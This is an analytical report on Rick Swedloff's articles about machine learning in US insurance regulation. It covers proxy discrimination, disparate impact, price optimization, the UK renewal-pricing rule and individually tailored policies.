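# Rick Swedloff's "The New Regulatory Imperative for Insurance" on machine-learning pricing

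## How states controlled insurance prices, and Swedloff's first warning in 2014

Rick Swedloff's *The New Regulatory Imperative for Insurance*, published in the Boston College Law Review in 2020, is about how artificial intelligence affects the rules that protect insurance buyers in the United States. Swedloff is a professor at Rutgers Law School and was its vice dean when the article came out. He previously litigated commercial, tort and insurance cases at the firm Dechert in Philadelphia, according to Rutgers Law School's faculty page *Rick Swedloff*. He argues that insurers are turning to machine learning to set prices, tailor policies, advise buyers and handle claims. Machine learning software finds patterns in large bodies of data without a person first choosing which facts matter. The states designed their protections around older methods, and Swedloff thinks those protections are failing.

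Insurance pricing affects most households. Almost every state requires car owners to carry liability insurance, banks generally refuse a mortgage on an uninsured house, and many families count on life insurance to replace a lost income. Insurers price each of these policies using data about the buyer, and state law, far more than federal law, limits which data they may use.

### How an insurer sets a price

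An insurer estimates how likely a customer is to suffer a loss during the policy period and how large that loss would be. It cannot know this for one person, so it looks at the past losses of similar people. It sorts policyholders into groups by expected loss so that it can charge each group its own price. This sorting, called risk classification, relies partly on traits such as age, health or the presence of smoke detectors, and partly on the customer's own record of claims.

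Suppose 100 drivers want cover against a crash that would cost $10,000. Fifty of them have a 5 percent chance of such a crash in the coming year and fifty have a 15 percent chance. Leaving aside overheads and profit, a driver in the safer half costs the insurer $500 on average and a driver in the riskier half costs $1,500. These are the actuarially fair prices, which match each policyholder's expected loss. An insurer that cannot tell the drivers apart has to charge all of them $1,000. The safer drivers then pay $500 more than they cost, and the extra money covers the shortfall on the riskier drivers, which economists call a cross-subsidy.

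At $1,000, some of the safer drivers may go without insurance. This tendency of low-risk people to leave, and high-risk people to buy, when both face the same price is called adverse selection. If all the safer drivers left, the insurer would collect $1,000 from people who cost it $1,500. A competitor that could identify the safer drivers could cause the same result by offering them cover for $600. Insurers therefore classify finely, both to win low-risk customers and to avoid being left with the high-risk ones. They also do it to reduce moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care because the policy covers the loss. A driver whose premium goes up with speeding has a reason to slow down.

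These justifications are weaker in some markets than in others. Swedloff cites work by David Hemenway and Peter Siegelman suggesting that cautious people are sometimes the keenest buyers of insurance, which is the reverse of adverse selection. In *Understanding Insurance Antidiscrimination Laws* (2014), Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz point out that pricing can only curb moral hazard if the policyholder controls the trait in question and the trait helps to cause the loss. Drivers can't change their age, for example. They add that money spent on luring good customers away from a rival can be a pure waste for society, since the same people have insurance before and after.

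### What the states regulate, and why

In a well-functioning market, competition would push each premium toward the customer's expected cost without a regulator, but Swedloff gives several reasons why insurance is not such a market. An insurer cannot watch how a customer behaves after the sale, and the customer has little idea how likely the loss is, how the company invests its money or how it treats people who claim. Buyers also judge policies badly. They pay now for a policy they may not use for years, so they get almost no feedback on whether they chose well, and many underestimate risks or shop on price alone. A company that sells thin coverage cheaply can drive out one that sells good coverage.

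His other reason is that so much depends on insurance. A car policy pays the victims of a crash, and a homeowners policy protects the lender's collateral. States therefore sometimes want to keep people insured who couldn't afford an actuarially fair price. Many states make insurers share the cost of covering drivers who are too risky for the ordinary market.

Rate regulation is the oldest of the relevant controls. Congress left insurance regulation to the states in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, and most states require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. A rate is excessive if it brings in more than the insurer needs to cover expected losses, expenses and a reasonable profit, after allowing for investment income. It is inadequate if it will not cover future claims. A company that undercharges can take customers from sounder rivals and then fail when the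 claims arrive.

The third test, which bars unfairly discriminatory rates, is easy to misunderstand because the phrase does not by itself refer to race or sex. In insurance law, a rate is unfairly discriminatory when a price difference does not reflect a difference in expected cost. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' body, drafts model laws that states may adopt. Under its model rating law, unfair discrimination exists where "price differentials fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses." The test is aimed at cross-subsidies between policyholders. In the example above, a safe driver who pays $1,000 may have grounds for a complaint under this test, but a risky driver who pays $1,500 does not, whatever group that driver belongs to.

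Swedloff offers little defense of these tests. They date from a time when fire insurers pooled claims data and suggested common rates, and legislators feared a cartel. Insurers now compete on price, and he concedes that the justification for still checking whether rates are excessive or discriminatory is "unclear."

Any protection for particular groups comes from separate statutes. Some states forbid insurers to price by race, religion or national origin, and some add sex, age or sexual orientation for certain kinds of insurance. Avraham and colleagues coded the laws of all fifty states and the District of Columbia for nine traits and five lines of insurance. More than half of the jurisdictions had no ban on the use of race for life, health or disability insurance, though the researchers had expected to find a ban everywhere. Twenty-three had none for car insurance, and seventeen had none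 for property and casualty insurance, which includes homeowners policies. These counts are more than a decade old, and a missing ban does not establish that insurers in that state charged by race.

Even where a ban exists, it usually stops an insurer only from entering the trait itself into the formula. Birnbaum (2020), in *Addressing Systemic Racism in Insurance*, a presentation for the consumer group Center for Economic Justice, quoted a rating provision that let insurers classify risks by anything except race, color, creed or national origin. Under such a provision, an insurer in a segregated city could still price by zip code. The zip code would then be a proxy, meaning a permitted trait, or a combination of permitted traits, that stands in for a prohibited one. When Avraham and colleagues did their count, only Mississippi and Massachusetts barred the use of location or zip code in property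 and casualty insurance. Attention to proxies has grown since, and NCOIL's *Property/Casualty Insurance Modernization Act* (2026), a model law from an association of state insurance legislators, classifies proxy discrimination as unfairly discriminatory.

Most of the bans also do not cover disparate impact, which occurs when a rule places a heavier burden on a protected group without mentioning that group, whatever the intent. Federal law adds little here outside health and homeowners insurance.

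Swedloff attributes the weakness of the bans partly to a disagreement about fairness that is also present in the statutes. If a protected group has higher average losses, a law that forbids insurers to charge for the difference makes everyone else pay more than they cost. This cross-subsidy conflicts with the rate test. People who think everyone should pay for their own risk will find the bans hard to defend, while those who think people should not pay for risks they never chose will want more of them. Swedloff gives the example of women who have suffered domestic abuse. They need more medical care over their lives through no fault of their own, and a higher premium cannot change what happened to them.

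Besides controlling prices, states use form regulation to control the wording and minimum content of policies, on the theory that few buyers can read a policy well enough to protect themselves. Many states require life insurance policies to include a clause that stops the insurer from contesting the policy once it has been in force for two years. Some require a homeowners policy to pay an innocent co-owner, such as a wife whose husband burns down their house. Courts also interpret ambiguous wording in light of what the policyholder could reasonably have expected.

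States also oversee claims, because an insurer earns investment income on premiums for as long as it delays payment. Under an NAIC model law, refusing a claim without a reasonable investigation is an unfair practice. Swedloff describes enforcement as "largely toothless" because violations have to be habitual or flagrant and the fines are small compared with an insurer's premium income. Regulators collect data on how often and how quickly companies pay, but they keep most of it from the public. A policyholder can sue for bad faith, but in many states must prove that the insurer had no reasonable basis for refusing the claim and either knew this or recklessly ignored it.

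### The 2014 article

In *Risk Classification's Big Data (R)evolution*, Swedloff (2014) had already asked what would happen to one part of this system, the bans on pricing by protected traits, once algorithms did the classifying. He prepared the article for a conference at the University of Connecticut, when insurers had been slow to adopt the new methods. He used "big data" mainly to mean a technique, the use of algorithms to search messy and varied records for anything correlated with loss. These records included phone logs, social media posts and readings from sensors in cars. He assumed for the sake of argument that the data were sound and the correlations genuine, so the problem he describes would remain even if an insurer corrected every error in its data.

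Swedloff gives the example of internet searches for the time of sundown, which Jews may make more often than other people because the Sabbath begins at sundown on Friday. An algorithm that compared search histories with medical costs might find that these searches correlate with Tay-Sachs, an inherited disease that is more common among Jews. The insurer would then charge the searchers more. It could do this without asking about religion or noticing who was paying more. Neither a law against using religion as a rating factor nor a law that depended on the insurer's intent would prevent this. The example is hypothetical, as are Swedloff's others, such as Twitter users who follow the boxer Manny Pacquiao and may be more likely to be of Filipino descent.

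Swedloff spends much of the article on how this kind of opacity affects the familiar arguments over risk classification, and concludes that each side loses some of them. Insurers can no longer argue that higher premiums reduce moral hazard, because customers who don't know why their premium is high cannot respond to it. In his invented example, giving up sundown searches would not make anyone healthier either. Critics of classification lose part of their case too. Openly charging a group more can stigmatize it and reinforce the belief that its members deserve their bad luck, but Swedloff thinks these harms fade when neither the public nor the policyholders can see who is paying more. That seems right only as long as nobody checks who is paying more, which he later proposes that regulators do.

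The insurers' remaining arguments are adverse selection and the claim that low-risk customers should not have to pay for others. The objection is still that a group, perhaps one with a long history of mistreatment, is paying more for something its members can hardly do without. Swedloff thinks which side should win depends on what a state believes a given line of insurance is for. If a state sees homeowners insurance mainly as a way to spread losses across society, it should object when a protected group pays more, even if the higher price is actuarially accurate. It has no reason to object if it sees the insurance as a way to match price to risk.

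For states of the first kind, he proposed changing the legal test from discriminatory intent to disparate impact. Regulators would examine the prices a formula produced instead of the traits that went into it. Insurers would have to check their prices for patterns, such as African Americans paying more for a particular kind of coverage. Regulators would then decide whether the difference was acceptable for that line of insurance, and legislators should prohibit it where it was not. Swedloff described the same sequence in an undated Rutgers profile from around this time, saying that regulators will "have to determine first whether some groups feel a disparate impact" and then whether the burden matters.

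The proposal lacks detail where a regulator would need it most. It sets no threshold for how large a difference must be to count as a burden, and it provides no method for an insurer with no record of its customers' race to make the comparison.

His proposals on privacy are more concrete, though he took much of their substance from other scholars' work on credit scoring and data brokers. They address the risk that an insurer barred from asking about sexual orientation, for example, could find it on social media or predict it from other behavior. Swedloff wanted regulators to audit the data sets that insurers mine, together with the source code and the programmers' notes on variables and inferences. Regulators would check whether insurers had stripped personal details from the data behind the predictions, whether insurers were gathering facts they should not have, and whether the predictions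 went too far. He also suggested hearings for people who believe an insurer has collected or used improper data about them. He wrote that all of this requires regulators who can analyze the inputs, the algorithms and the outputs. As a supporting example, he reported as fact that the retailer Target had worked out from shopping patterns which of its customers were pregnant, but in 2020 he called the story apocryphal.

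The 2014 article covers only risk pricing and privacy. Swedloff noted at the start that insurers might also use big data to identify the customers most likely to buy or to switch companies, and to separate honest claims from fraudulent ones, but he set both uses aside. He did not discuss policy wording or automated advice to buyers. The article uses "price discrimination" to mean charging more for higher risk. It does not cover charging two equally risky customers different prices because one is less likely to leave, which Swedloff took up in 2020.

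## The 2020 argument on proxies and unexplainable prices

In January 2019 New York's insurance regulator, the Department of Financial Services, sent life insurers a letter about outside data and algorithms. In 2017 it had asked them what they were using, giving credit scores, purchasing habits and educational attainment as examples. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *New York Department of Financial Services Addresses Use of External Consumer Data* (2019), insurers could not use such data, or a model that drew on it, unless they could establish that the sources did not rely in any way on race, national origin, sexual orientation or any other protected trait. They also had to give customers specific reasons for a refusal or a higher price, and could not use the secrecy of a vendor's algorithm as an excuse for not doing so.

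Swedloff opens the 2020 article with this letter. He sees it as the classic regulatory response, in which regulators ban certain inputs and ask for a causal story, meaning an explanation of why a trait makes a loss more likely, not just evidence that the two are correlated. He thinks neither measure works once a model searches for correlations on its own.

That reading is a little unfair to New York. The department wanted "a valid explanation or rationale for any claimed correlation or causal connection," in Sullivan & Cromwell's summary, so a good explanation of a correlation might have been enough. The department was also worried about proxies. Carlton Fields' *NY DFS Delivers an Icy Blast to Insurers Using External Data Sources*, a law firm's hostile commentary, quotes its warnings that location, credit and education data could hide race-based underwriting and that some models could have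 a disparate impact. Swedloff's introduction mentions neither warning. But as Carlton Fields complained, the department did not explain how to determine a disparate impact, and Swedloff's argument is strongest on that point.

### How a model can rebuild a banned trait

Swedloff writes that in traditional underwriting, people choose the variables. A homeowners insurer starts with the age of the house, its materials and its distance from a fire station because these have predicted losses before. A machine-learning model can also take in tweets, searches and shopping records, and it repeatedly adjusts the weight on each item until it finds a better way to score the risk.

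Machine-learning pricing differs less sharply from earlier methods than this suggests. Generalized linear models, which estimate the weights on many variables at once, became the foundation of many rating plans in the 1990s, according to the American Academy of Actuaries (2026). But actuaries using them still decide which variables and combinations to include, and the Academy accepts that newer methods may raise different regulatory concerns.

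Swedloff supposes that a protected group has higher losses and that the state bans the group as a rating factor. After the insurer removes the trait from the data, the model may put weight on an obvious proxy such as zip code, which the insurer can also remove. The model may then use a proxy that nobody recognizes, so a regulator could read the full list of variables without noticing that one stood in for race. Or no single variable may be a proxy, but several harmless-looking ones may track the group when the model combines them, in ways that Swedloff says "could be impenetrable." He concedes in a footnote that older methods could do this too, but he thinks the risk is higher now because models use so many more variables.

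The following example of the last situation was invented for this report. Two groups of equal size live in a state that bans pricing by group. Members of group A cost their insurer an average of $600 a year, and members of group B cost $900. The insurer asks customers whether they own a bicycle and whether they rent a storage unit. Half of each group says yes to each question, but the two answers match (both yes or both no) for 90 percent of group A and only 10 percent of group B. Within each group, the answers are unrelated to losses.

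If the insurer prices on the bicycle question alone, everyone pays $750, because the bicycle owners are half A and half B, and so are the people without bicycles. Pricing on the storage question alone gives the same result. An auditor who tested the questions one at a time would find no link to either the group or losses.

A model that uses both questions together does find a difference in average cost. Among customers whose answers match, 90 percent belong to group A, so they cost an average of 0.9 × $600 + 0.1 × $900 = $630. Customers whose answers differ cost an average of 0.1 × $600 + 0.9 × $900 = $870. If the insurer charges those amounts, group A pays an average of 0.9 × $630 + 0.1 × $870 = $654, and group B pays an average of $846.

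| What the insurer prices on | Group A's average price | Group B's average price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either question alone | $750 | $750 | $0 |
| Both questions together | $654 | $846 | $192 |
| Group membership (banned) | $600 | $900 | $300 |

The insurer has recovered almost two-thirds of the forbidden price difference without knowing who belongs to which group. Its prices also pass the usual test for unfairly discriminatory rates, since the people who pay $870 cost $870 on average. Computing the group averages of $654 and $846 requires knowing each customer's group. A regulator with only the formula and the customers' answers would see two prices, each paid by half of the customers.

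An actuary could find this pair by hand if there were only two questions, but 1,000 variables form 499,500 pairs and many more combinations of three or more. Swedloff shows that an insurer's model could behave this way, but he gives no example of one that has, and he does not establish how often it happens or how large the effect is.

### Prices without a causal story

Swedloff's other complaint is that nobody can tell a causal story covering all the characteristics a model uses, because there are too many. This differs from the common complaint that nobody can see inside an algorithm. He puts it most plainly in *Algorithms and AI Are Radically Changing Insurance*, an essay for ProMarket, a University of Chicago blog, where he grants that one can work out which characteristics a model uses. The essay is undated, but in it he calls New York's letter recent and signs as vice dean, a post he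 took up in 2019 according to Rutgers Law School. In the law review article, he writes that a story built from thousands of characteristics would be "at best, a post hoc rationalization."

Swedloff's example is a hypothetical correlation between death and a person's number of Twitter followers. One could say that people who tweet a lot gain followers and exercise less, and so die earlier. Swedloff dismisses this as a narrative constructed after the fact, and asks whether having such a story makes the price any fairer. He calls the question complex and doesn't answer it. Regulators use causal stories to check that a price follows risk and to decide whether insurers should use a trait at all, but the stories don't help with either task if insurers can invent a plausible one for any correlation.

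Insurers used correlations with no obvious cause long before machine learning. Swedloff mentions credit scores, which predict car insurance losses even though paying bills late does not cause crashes. He cites research by Patrick Brockett and Linda Golden suggesting that risky driving and financial risk-taking may have common psychological and biological roots. The online insurer Lemonade points out that a credit score is still a three-digit number based on five understandable factors, so people can argue about whether it is a fair basis for a premium. Lemonade acknowledges that AI could change that.

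Swedloff cites *Insurance Without Cause*, an unpublished 2020 manuscript he wrote with James Davey, for the claim that these models do not work by creating causal stories. The manuscript does not appear in Rutgers Law School's list of his publications. Regulators are still interested in causes. An undated Casualty Actuarial Society report describes the insurance commissioner Jon Godfread urging the industry to move from correlation to "understandable causation" in the scores it calculates from driving data.

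### Judging prices by their effect on groups

As in 2014, Swedloff wants regulators to look for disparate impact instead of concentrating on intentional discrimination. The 2020 paper adds that regulators should start by letting insurers gather data on race and pricing, and should publish the data so that outside researchers can check whether vulnerable groups pay more. Regulators would then decide whether a difference matters, based on the line of insurance, the possible causal explanation and the social importance of the coverage.

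This at least addresses the problem that an insurer with no record of its customers' race cannot compare what customers of different races pay. But it conflicts with the letter in which New York told insurers to avoid outside data sources that even collect prohibited traits. In slides published by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2019), Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota similarly proposed insurance data like the data mortgage lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. He also proposed letting people sue over disparate impact, focusing on proxy discrimination and prices that do not reflect risk.

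Swedloff tests his approach on three cases. The easiest is life insurance, where older people would pay more even if the insurer never used age. He finds this defensible because older people are more likely to die during the policy period, and because they have had longer to save, so their families may depend less on their future earnings.

Homeowners insurance is a harder case. Insurers have a statistical reason to price by local crime rates, because burglaries produce claims, but high-crime areas may also be home mainly to people of color. Charging the same price everywhere would make homeowners in safer areas subsidize those in high-crime areas, where higher prices might encourage efforts such as community policing. But the crime may have historical causes, residents may not be able to afford to move, and lenders require the coverage. Swedloff leans toward a cross-subsidy but does not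 fully commit to it. Federal housing regulators had already adopted a rule against discriminatory effects in 2013 and interpreted it to cover homeowners insurance.

Swedloff's health insurance case is hypothetical, since the Affordable Care Act bars insurers from pricing by sex. Without that law, premiums for women in their twenties and thirties might jump because pregnancy and childbirth are expensive. He thinks it unreasonable to charge the whole cost to women, because men are also involved in having children and society values children.

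Swedloff tells regulators to weigh the causal story after arguing that these models cannot supply one. His cases suggest a way around this difficulty, though he does not spell it out. Each of his causal stories explains why a group has higher losses, and a regulator can investigate that without understanding the formula. In the invented example, the regulator could ignore bicycles and storage units and ask why group B costs $900. The regulator would need claims data by group, as well as prices, to tell whether group B really costs more or the model is overcharging it.

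Even then, the causal explanation does little to settle the cases. The cause is clear in all three, and perhaps clearest for childbirth, where Swedloff rejects the higher price. His conclusions seem to depend mostly on who needs the insurance and who ought to share the cost. That may be the right way to decide, but it means a legislature will have to choose, and better data will only help it estimate how much is at stake. Swedloff does not return to the Twitter example, where nobody knows the cause, although it is the case his approach most needs to handle.

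Carlton Fields objects to any disparate impact test. Drawing on a 2009 paper by Michael Miller, the firm argues that protected groups are never spread evenly across risk classes, so almost any accurate rating factor could fail the test. Removing accurate factors would then create cross-subsidies and adverse selection. This is a serious objection to an automatic ban, but a weaker one to Swedloff's approach, which treats a disparate impact as a reason to investigate and accepts some of the resulting prices. However, he sets no threshold, so an insurer could not know beforehand which differences a regulator would tolerate.

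### Technical replies

Statisticians can give a customer reasons for a price even when the model is complicated. A common method uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory. It starts from the average price, adds the customer's traits in every possible order, and averages how much the price changes when each trait is added. In the invented example, the average is $750 and a customer with matching answers pays $630. In either order, the first answer added doesn't change the price and the second lowers it by $120. Averaged over the two orders, each answer accounts for $60 of the reduction.

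An insurer could send a customer that explanation, and it would be accurate, but it would not show why matching answers are associated with lower losses or that they mostly identify group A. Explanation methods therefore partly meet New York's demand for specific reasons, but they do not refute Swedloff's point about causes.

Measuring fairness is a different problem because reasonable standards conflict. *The Discriminating (Pricing) Actuary* (Frees and Huang, 2021) reviews social and economic principles for judging when it is appropriate for insurers to treat people differently. Two simple standards show the conflict. If the groups must pay the same on average, everyone in the example should pay $750. If each group must cover its own costs, group A should pay $600 and group B $900. The proxy prices satisfy neither standard. Group B pays $192 more than group A, which looks like a disparate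 impact, but it also pays $54 less than it costs, and group A makes up the shortfall, so whether group B has a complaint depends on the standard.

Other methods remove the proxy effect itself. The actuarial researchers Mathias Lindholm, Ronald Richman, Andreas Tsanakas and Mario Wüthrich have proposed one that first includes the protected trait in the model. In the example, the model would then estimate costs of $600 for group A and $900 for group B, whatever their answers. The insurer next calculates what each customer would cost as a member of either group and averages the two figures, weighted by the groups' shares of the population. Everyone pays $750, because the bicycle and storage answers predicted cost only through group membership.

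Now suppose a burglar alarm cuts expected losses by $100 in both groups. The method keeps the $100 discount because the alarm predicts losses within each group. If 80 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B have alarms, group A will still pay $40 less on average. Removing a proxy effect does not remove every disparate impact, so someone must still decide whether the $40 difference is acceptable. That decision is easier than the ones Swedloff worries about, because the regulator at least knows where the difference comes from. The method requires data on group membership, which supports his call to collect it.

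Lemonade argues the opposite, that finer pricing can reduce bias. Its example is again the credit score, which many states allow insurers to use and which can change a premium by as much as 288 percent. Lemonade says credit scores also predict skin color and so act as a proxy for race. An insurer that knew more about each person would have less need for this crude measure.

This is right about individuals, but groups would not necessarily end up paying similar amounts. Suppose that two-thirds of group B cost $600 each, the same as everyone in group A, and the remaining third cost $1,500. Group B still averages $900. An insurer that could identify the risky third would charge the other two-thirds $600, which would benefit them, but the average difference between the groups would grow from $192 to $300. Pricing can also become so precise that it defeats the purpose of insurance. Justin Sydnor,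 an insurance economist, warns in the Wisconsin School of Business' *The Crystal Ball Paradox* (2026) that insurance works because neither side knows who will have a loss. If an insurer could foresee each loss exactly, the premium would equal the cost of the loss.

Finer pricing also requires more information about each customer, which raises separate concerns for Swedloff about privacy and data ownership. Insurers used to rely mainly on application forms because background checks were expensive. They can now cheaply buy search, shopping and location records from data brokers and so get around limits on what they may ask, a risk he had already raised in 2014. He asks regulators to consider limits but proposes none in particular. Ownership matters because many customers now generate the data themselves, for instance with devices that record how fast they drive and how hard they brake. It is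 unclear whether a good driver can take that record to a new insurer, or whether a bad driver can stop the old insurer from passing it on. Swedloff applies the point in the ProMarket essay to John Hancock, a life insurer that began using wearable devices and phone apps to price policies in 2018. The company owns the data, he writes, so customers who have proved they are healthy may be unable to prove it to a competitor. An insurer in that position could charge its safest customers more than a competitive price.

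## The 2020 argument beyond risk pricing

Swedloff thinks AI makes insurers more likely to overcharge a driver because he never complains about his premium, sell a homeowner a policy that lacks a standard protection, or underpay a claim. A test for disparate impact would not address the first two problems. People who don't complain, for example, are not a protected group. He therefore asks regulators to do more than change their test for discrimination. He wants them to "shift some of their attention from their traditional mandates" and examine how software sets each customer's price, chooses the coverage and values the claim.

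### Charging loyal customers more

Insurers can use AI to estimate what a customer is willing to pay as well as what the customer will cost. Price discrimination, which insurers call price optimization, means charging people with the same expected cost different prices based on what they are willing to pay. Swedloff imagines two drivers who are equally likely to crash and have both been with the same insurer for ten years. Driver A has never complained about the price. Driver B shops around, calls to complain and has threatened to leave. At renewal, the insurer may offer B a lower price. According to a 2015 National Public Radio report, the difference could be as much as 30 percent, so if B paid $1,000, A could pay $1,300 for the same coverage.

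Before AI, insurers used cruder versions of this, such as giving new customers temporary discounts and undercharging teenage drivers to keep their parents' business. The Insurance Information Institute, a trade association, defends price optimization as an extension of such practices. NAMIC, the mutual insurers' association, argues in an undated statement, *Price optimization*, that nobody can forecast losses precisely and that business judgment has always played a role in pricing. That is true, but it is not a reason to base that judgment on whether a customer is likely to leave.

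The institute also argues that the practice cannot hurt consumers because so many companies sell car and homeowners insurance. Swedloff finds this puzzling because, in a competitive market, another insurer should win driver A's business by offering him $1,000, so the practice should not exist. He is also puzzled that consumer advocates want insurance regulators to stop something that airlines, hotels and cable companies do freely.

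Swedloff argues that drivers and homeowners, unlike cable subscribers, can hardly go without insurance. They also rarely switch insurers. In a Consumer Reports survey he cites, only 9 percent of homeowners had done so in the previous three years. An insurer that has dealt with someone for a decade also has a long record of how that person reacts to price increases.

With that record, the insurer can take what economists call the consumer surplus, the difference between what a buyer would have paid and the competitive price. If driver A would pay $1,300 before looking elsewhere, the insurer can take the $300 he should have kept in a competitive market. Swedloff accepts that this may only transfer money from customers to companies, with no overall loss, since A would have bought the insurance anyway. He is also wary of keeping rate regulation merely because states have always had it. He finds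 "some continued justification" for a ban, which is a hesitant conclusion after a fairly strong argument.

His hesitation owes much to Daniel Schwarcz, whose *Ending Public Utility Style Rate Regulation in Insurance* (2018) he cites repeatedly. Schwarcz argued that competition should now remove excessive rates and unjustified cross-subsidies without a regulator's help. According to Shearer's rebuttal, *Regulating Insurance as a Public Utility* (2026), Schwarcz also thought that rate regulation increased moral hazard by narrowing the price gap between safe and risky customers, and that price caps pushed risky customers into inferior state-organized pools. Schwarcz and Swedloff agree that regulators focus on the wrong problems. In *Towards a Civil Rights Approach to Insurance Anti-Discrimination Law* (2020), Schwarcz complained that states keep an "antiquated, ineffective, and inefficient scheme"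 of rate review while ignoring disparate impact.

Price discrimination is a difficult case for Schwarcz, because competition has not removed this overcharge. At a 2018 conference honoring him, the consumer advocate Birny Birnbaum argued that companies can compete without the market being competitive for the people who pay. Birnbaum's example in *A Note on Competition in Personal Lines Property / Casualty Insurance Markets* (2018) was lender-placed insurance, where insurers compete for the lender's business but the borrower pays. Abolishing rate regulation could also remove the legal basis for stopping price discrimination, since states have generally relied on their existing rules against unfairly discriminatory rates.

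Shearer goes further and argues that competition raises prices, because insurers spend heavily on advertising and agents' commissions. Property and casualty insurers paid out an average of 72.7 percent of premiums in claims from 2014 to 2024, compared with around 80 percent from 1980 to 2000. Shearer calculates that this costs customers more than $100 billion a year. But most states already review rates, so the figures may also show how little those reviews achieve. Shearer proposes that states use their powers more forcefully.

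Swedloff's evidence that price discrimination is common is weak. He writes that about one-third of car insurers used some form of it, citing a 2014 survey by the consulting firm Towers Watson. But the passage he quotes is about "price integration," a broader practice that combines models of customer behavior with models of losses. Two-thirds of insurers did not use price integration for any product, which is apparently where his one-third comes from, and most had not yet moved on to price optimization. NAMIC also maintains that few property and casualty insurers have adopted price optimization, though it has an interest in saying so.

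### Bans in the states and in Britain

In October 2014, Maryland became the first state to declare price optimization illegal, according to Insurance Journal's *Price Optimization and Insurance* (2026). Its regulator described a model that could give a lower price to policyholders who had complained, on the theory that they would not accept an increase. Driver B receives the same discount. Ohio, California, New York and Florida had followed Maryland by May 2015.

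Swedloff wrote in 2020 that the NAIC was still considering whether to issue guidance. But the task force whose 2015 paper he cites had already advised states to treat pricing based on a customer's willingness to shop as unfair discrimination. The Consumer Federation of America (2018) quoted the task force's recommendation that two customers with the same risk profile "should be charged the same premium for the same coverage."

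The number of states with limits seems to have changed little since. Swedloff cites a list of 18 states and the District of Columbia that had limited or banned the practice by May 2016. Insurance Journal's columnist counted at least 18 states and the District in February 2026, and a group of economists counted 20 states in April. These limits leave insurers some room. The columnist says insurers can properly charge for differences in administrative costs, and suspects some discounts reward an agent's pleading more than a customer's low risk.

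The effects of a ban are easier to see in the United Kingdom. Its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, found that insurers were raising prices each year for customers who renewed, a practice known as price walking. Since January 1, 2022, the regulator has barred insurers from charging customers more to renew home or motor insurance than they would charge an equivalent new customer.

The British market also helps to explain Swedloff's puzzle about competition. Insurers competed mainly for new customers, whom they attracted with low first-year prices, and then made their money from the people who stayed. Competition in such a market gives driver B a discount without protecting driver A, so a ban is likely to raise B's price. Swedloff does not discuss this increase, although the British regulator acknowledged that people who switched regularly might be worse off.

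The regulator's economists assessed the rule in *Evaluation Paper 25/2* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025). Existing home insurance customers paid an average of £95.38 more than new ones before the rule and £49.17 more after it. In motor insurance, customers who renew are safer on average and should pay less, but before the rule they paid only £20.76 less than new customers. That difference grew to £109.19, mostly because prices for new customers rose.

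These averages reflect inflation and other changes as well as the rule. Chan and colleagues tried to isolate the rule's effect. They estimated that it had lowered motor premiums by £6.63 per policy, and they found no statistically significant effect on home premiums. Their central estimate of motorists' total savings over ten years was £1.6 billion, with a range from £163 million to £3 billion. The regulator had predicted savings of £2.5 billion for motor insurance and £4.2 billion for motor and home insurance combined.

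Coen, Gavazza and colleagues (2026) report in *Regulating Inaction* that insurers also found a way around much of the rule. They analyzed 8 million inquiries on a price comparison website between 2019 and 2023. The rule ties a product's renewal price to the price new buyers pay for the same product. An insurer with many loyal customers can therefore keep its existing product expensive and launch a cheaper one for new buyers. The third of firms with the most existing customers increased the number of products they offered by 50 percent, while the number at other firms barely changed.

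Customers who did not switch products still paid 40 percent more than the cheapest available price after the rule took effect. Some of that difference may reflect better coverage or a preferred brand rather than a penalty for loyalty. Even so, Coen and colleagues give regulators a reason to compare prices across an insurer's range of products. A state that checked only whether equally risky buyers of one policy paid the same price could miss such a penalty.

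### Policies written for one person

Swedloff thinks AI could eventually go beyond extra products and write a different policy for each customer. He sees three dangers for form regulation. An individually written policy might leave out coverage that the state requires. Its wording might be new to the courts, which might read it more narrowly than the standard clauses they have interpreted for years. Customers also could not compare it with anything else on sale.

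His example is Sherpa, a British company that advertised an AI called "The Brain" and promised to fit insurance to each customer's life. It planned to use customers' phone data to turn coverage on and off, so that car insurance would run only during a drive and travel insurance would start with a vacation. This could save money, but a car insured only while being driven would not be covered for theft from the driveway.

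Swedloff acknowledges that Sherpa had delivered none of this when he wrote. It was an intermediary that charged a monthly fee to keep a customer's policies in one account, and the policies seemed to come from ordinary insurers. Customers might be able to change their coverage, but it did not change automatically. Swedloff uses the company as a warning about the future, so his concerns about individually written policies rest on advertising, not on any policy an insurer had sold.

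Existing law would also deal with some of the danger. Some states, Swedloff notes, impose minimum coverage whatever the policy says, and new wording would not help an insurer there. Courts' sympathy for policyholders might also make unclear wording risky for insurers. Buyers' loss of the ability to compare policies is harder to fix. If no two policies are alike, a buyer cannot tell whether a low price reflects a good deal or a missing protection, and may not find out until the insurer denies a claim.

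Helveston (2016), in *Consumer Protection in the Age of Big Data*, proposed requiring insurers to get authorization before modifying the policies they sell to individuals. No regulator could read millions of separate policies, so it would probably have to approve a menu of clauses and then examine how the software combined them. Swedloff similarly wants regulators to be able to evaluate the algorithm that matches customers to policy options.

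Software that advises buyers raises a related problem. Lemonade advertised that its bot Maya would "craft the perfect insurance for you." States require human agents to hold a license and take continuing education, but Swedloff found no equivalent for software in 2020. Courts offer little help because agents usually have no duty to tell customers what coverage they need, and companies can design their software to avoid taking on that duty. He wants regulators to test the advice for quality and bias, make companies keep it up to date, and require outside advisers to disclose who pays them. Most of the bots he found did only simple matching, much as online insurers had done since 1999.

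### When a small mistake can void a policy

If a customer makes an honest mistake on an application, the insurer can generally cancel the policy and refuse a claim only if the mistake was material and the insurer relied on it. A mistake is material if a reasonable insurer would have used the correct information in deciding whether to offer the policy or on what terms. The insurer relied on the mistake if that particular insurer would have acted differently with the correct information. Older law let an insurer refuse payment over any false statement, however trivial.

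Swedloff fears that AI could bring the older rule back. He imagines a man named Bernard who applies for homeowners insurance as "Bud," the name his friends use. The insurer has found through its model that Bernards have more losses than Buds, for no reason that anyone can identify. When Bernard later makes a claim, the insurer discovers his full name and shows that it relied on the mistake, because it would otherwise have charged him substantially more. If most insurers use such models, a court may also accept that a reasonable insurer would have used the name, in which case Bernard loses his coverage.

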